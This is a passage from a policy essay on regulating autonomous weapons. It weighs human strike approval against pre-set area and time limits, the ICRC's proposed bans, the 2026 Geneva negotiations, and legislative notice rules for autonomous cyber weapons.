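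The sergeant with twelve drones, for example, had ten seconds for each target. If a proper check takes two minutes, the army would need twelve officers working without a break to do her job. A rule on approval should therefore also limit how many proposals an officer may handle, and hold whoever decides on staffing responsible if the limit is exceeded.

Jamming is a harder problem because if the enemy cuts the link, nobody can approve an attack, and the weapon must either hold fire or continue alone. Holding fire protects civilians, but it lets the enemy disable the weapon with a transmitter. Letting the weapon continue removes human approval where the fighting is heaviest. The Pentagon has recognised the danger since its original 2012 directive, which listed degraded communications among the causes of unintended attacks, as the Federation of American Scientists noted.

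Limits that people set before launch don't depend on the link. If traffic is steady, the number of civilian vehicles a weapon scans is proportional to the area it searches multiplied by the time it stays active. Halving both cuts that number to a quarter. For the munitions that hit the family's van, it would fall from 60 to 15. The table shows the chance of at least one wrongful attack, again assuming independent errors.

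| Error rate per civilian vehicle | 60 vehicles scanned | 15 vehicles scanned |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 54% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 1.5% |

Strict limits make a weapon with good target recognition safer, but they can't make up for poor recognition. Even under strict limits, the inaccurate weapon is more likely than not to hit a civilian vehicle, so the commander shouldn't use it in a town. The same limits reduce the accurate weapon's risk from fairly small to very small.

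Limits are also better than approval at containing an accidental battle. A cap on strikes restricts the damage done before anyone can intervene. If two governments agree a truce while drones are out of contact, the drones could go on attacking for up to two hours under a two-hour time limit, but only 20 minutes under a 20-minute one. Limits also make it clear who is responsible, provided the officer who sets them has to sign for them.

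But they can't respond to a bus that arrives after launch. A sensible compromise would depend on the place. Near civilians, an officer would have to approve each strike over a live link, and the weapon would hold fire if the link failed. Over open sea or an empty stretch of front, it could attack without that approval, within tight limits. Armies would have to forgo some attacks in towns where the link is jammed. Supporters of autonomous weapons can fairly object that the army might shell the town instead, so the rule protects civilians only if it doesn't push commanders towards methods that harm them more.

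### The Red Cross's two bans

The ICRC wants a treaty that sets limits of this kind for most autonomous weapons. The treaty would ban outright those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand or predict, and those designed or used to apply force against people.

The ban on attacking people would cover the cases that software is least able to judge, such as a wounded soldier or one trying to surrender. It would have prohibited the reported Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, because the drones' targets included soldiers. But it wouldn't clearly apply to the attack in Zaporizhzhia, where the drone was probably looking for propane tanks, or to a munition that mistakes a family's van for an army lorry. People inside vehicles and buildings would have to rely on the ban on unpredictable weapons and the limits on area, time and targets.

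The ban on unpredictable weapons covers more of the danger, including escalation, but "sufficiently" is as vague as "appropriate". A commander can accurately predict that a weapon will hit about three civilian vehicles in a town without knowing which ones. The ICRC would consider that inadequate, since it expects the user to foresee whether every possible strike would be lawful. A government that accepts statistical predictions might consider the weapon thoroughly understood. Negotiators would have to agree on what "sufficiently" requires, or each army would apply its own interpretation.

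Neither ban would establish which leader is responsible for a violation. A treaty could require states to prosecute people who use a banned weapon, and a prosecutor would then need to prove only that they used it knowingly, not what they expected it to hit. That would remove much of the difficulty of prosecuting a commander. "War torts" would require the state to pay for the harm but would not hold the minister personally responsible.

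### Is existing law enough?

Opponents of a new treaty have long argued that the laws of war, including the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, already cover autonomous weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires states to review the legality of new weapons. A ban written for today's technology could prohibit a future weapon that would kill fewer people, and it might restrain only the governments that comply with it. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), some American military leaders have said that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

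Existing law does apply to autonomous weapons, and serious supporters of a treaty accept this. But lawyers disagree about what that law requires, as the dispute over verifying targets shows. States also tend to keep their weapon reviews secret, so a government can approve a weapon on an interpretation that nobody else accepts. The general rules also applied to landmines, and most states still decided they needed a specific ban. An opponent could answer that a good sensor can sometimes distinguish a soldier from a farmer, while a mine never can. That is a reason to regulate the two differently, but it doesn't show that autonomous weapons need no rules of their own.

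Holding rival states to the rules is harder, because outsiders can't easily verify compliance. A software update can let a drone that needed a pilot's approval attack without it. A treaty could require states to keep logs for investigators, but a state at war would be reluctant to hand them over.

### Who blocked what in Geneva

In October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling on the parties to the CCW to negotiate additional rules. allAfrica lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. On 21 November, the CCW's review conference gave its expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

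News reports gave rather different impressions of this decision. Anews led with the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called it a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The conference president, a Swiss diplomat, also called it a "significant achievement". The article didn't name any state that opposed a stronger mandate. Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency relaying Reuters, presented the result more as a failure. It reported that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. A proposal from Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama for formal treaty negotiations failed to win consensus.

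The two accounts are compatible, but Khaama's better explains why the mandate is so weak. A single party can block agreement, so it is hard to know whether any of the three would have held out alone. The October vote also overstates support in Geneva. The CCW has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of the 163 states that voted yes cannot take part in its decisions. A state can also support negotiations without wanting binding rules.

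Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one where no state has a veto, as states did with landmines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and Israel never joined the mine ban and probably wouldn't join this treaty either. It could still protect civilians where its members fight or sell weapons. It would do much less to reduce the risk of escalation, which is greatest between well-armed rivals, including some of the states most likely to stay out. Two rivals could reduce that risk without a global treaty, for example by agreeing that their patrol drones will never fire first.

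### Telling the legislature

A legislature can make its own government more answerable without waiting for an international agreement. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) propose that governments notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising certain autonomous cyber weapons. The rule would apply to offensive software that can start an operation without a person approving it at the time and that might affect civilian infrastructure. It would not apply to drones.

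The notice would confirm that the government had established who deployed the system and who was in command, and that someone had assessed proportionality. It would also describe the targets and foreseeable side effects. The committee could question the reviewers in private, then publish a summary without the secrets. Malik and colleagues think that a false written statement is easy to produce, but that officials would struggle to maintain a false story under repeated questioning. They know of no direct test of this idea.

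They also found that most legislatures couldn't receive such a notice under existing law. They examined six oversight bodies that might seem suitable, and at most one could receive one.

| Body | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| British Intelligence and Security Committee | It can examine an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation isn't ongoing |
| Australian joint committee on intelligence | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |
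| French parliamentary intelligence delegation | The law withholds ongoing operations and the government's instructions about them |
| German parliamentary control panel | It oversees the intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units |
| Indian standing committee on defence | It has no legal right to classified briefings |
| US congressional intelligence committees | They can receive notice of covert action, but military cyber operations follow other rules |

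Several of these bodies gained access to secrets by agreeing to stay out of current operations. Malik and colleagues suggest following Canada, where a minister can block a review of an ongoing operation but must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does. They would also require the government to give notice when it authorises the weapon. The notice has to be due at that point, because if it depended on completed internal findings, a government could avoid giving it by never completing them.

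American law already requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees in writing within 48 hours of certain sensitive operations, mainly ones to kill or capture particular people. For offensive cyber operations, it only has to brief them every three months. If autonomous attacks are reported only in quarterly briefings, the committees may never learn who authorised a particular one.

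The same idea could apply to physical weapons, but a notice for each attack would be nearly useless in a large war. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours, too many for any committee to review usefully. It would make more sense for the government to report the standing decisions behind the attacks: the target profile, the firing threshold, the area and time limits, the civilian-harm limit, and the name of whoever approved them. It would send another notice whenever it loosened any of these. In a case like Lavender, legislators could then have learned about a lower threshold from their own government, without relying on anonymous officers talking to a reporter.

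Notice wouldn't stop a battle between drones, which could end long before the 72 hours had passed. Notice could even help a leader share the blame, since he could say that the committee knew about the limits and didn't object. But legislators who expect to be blamed this way have a reason to read the notice carefully and to object before the weapons are launched.
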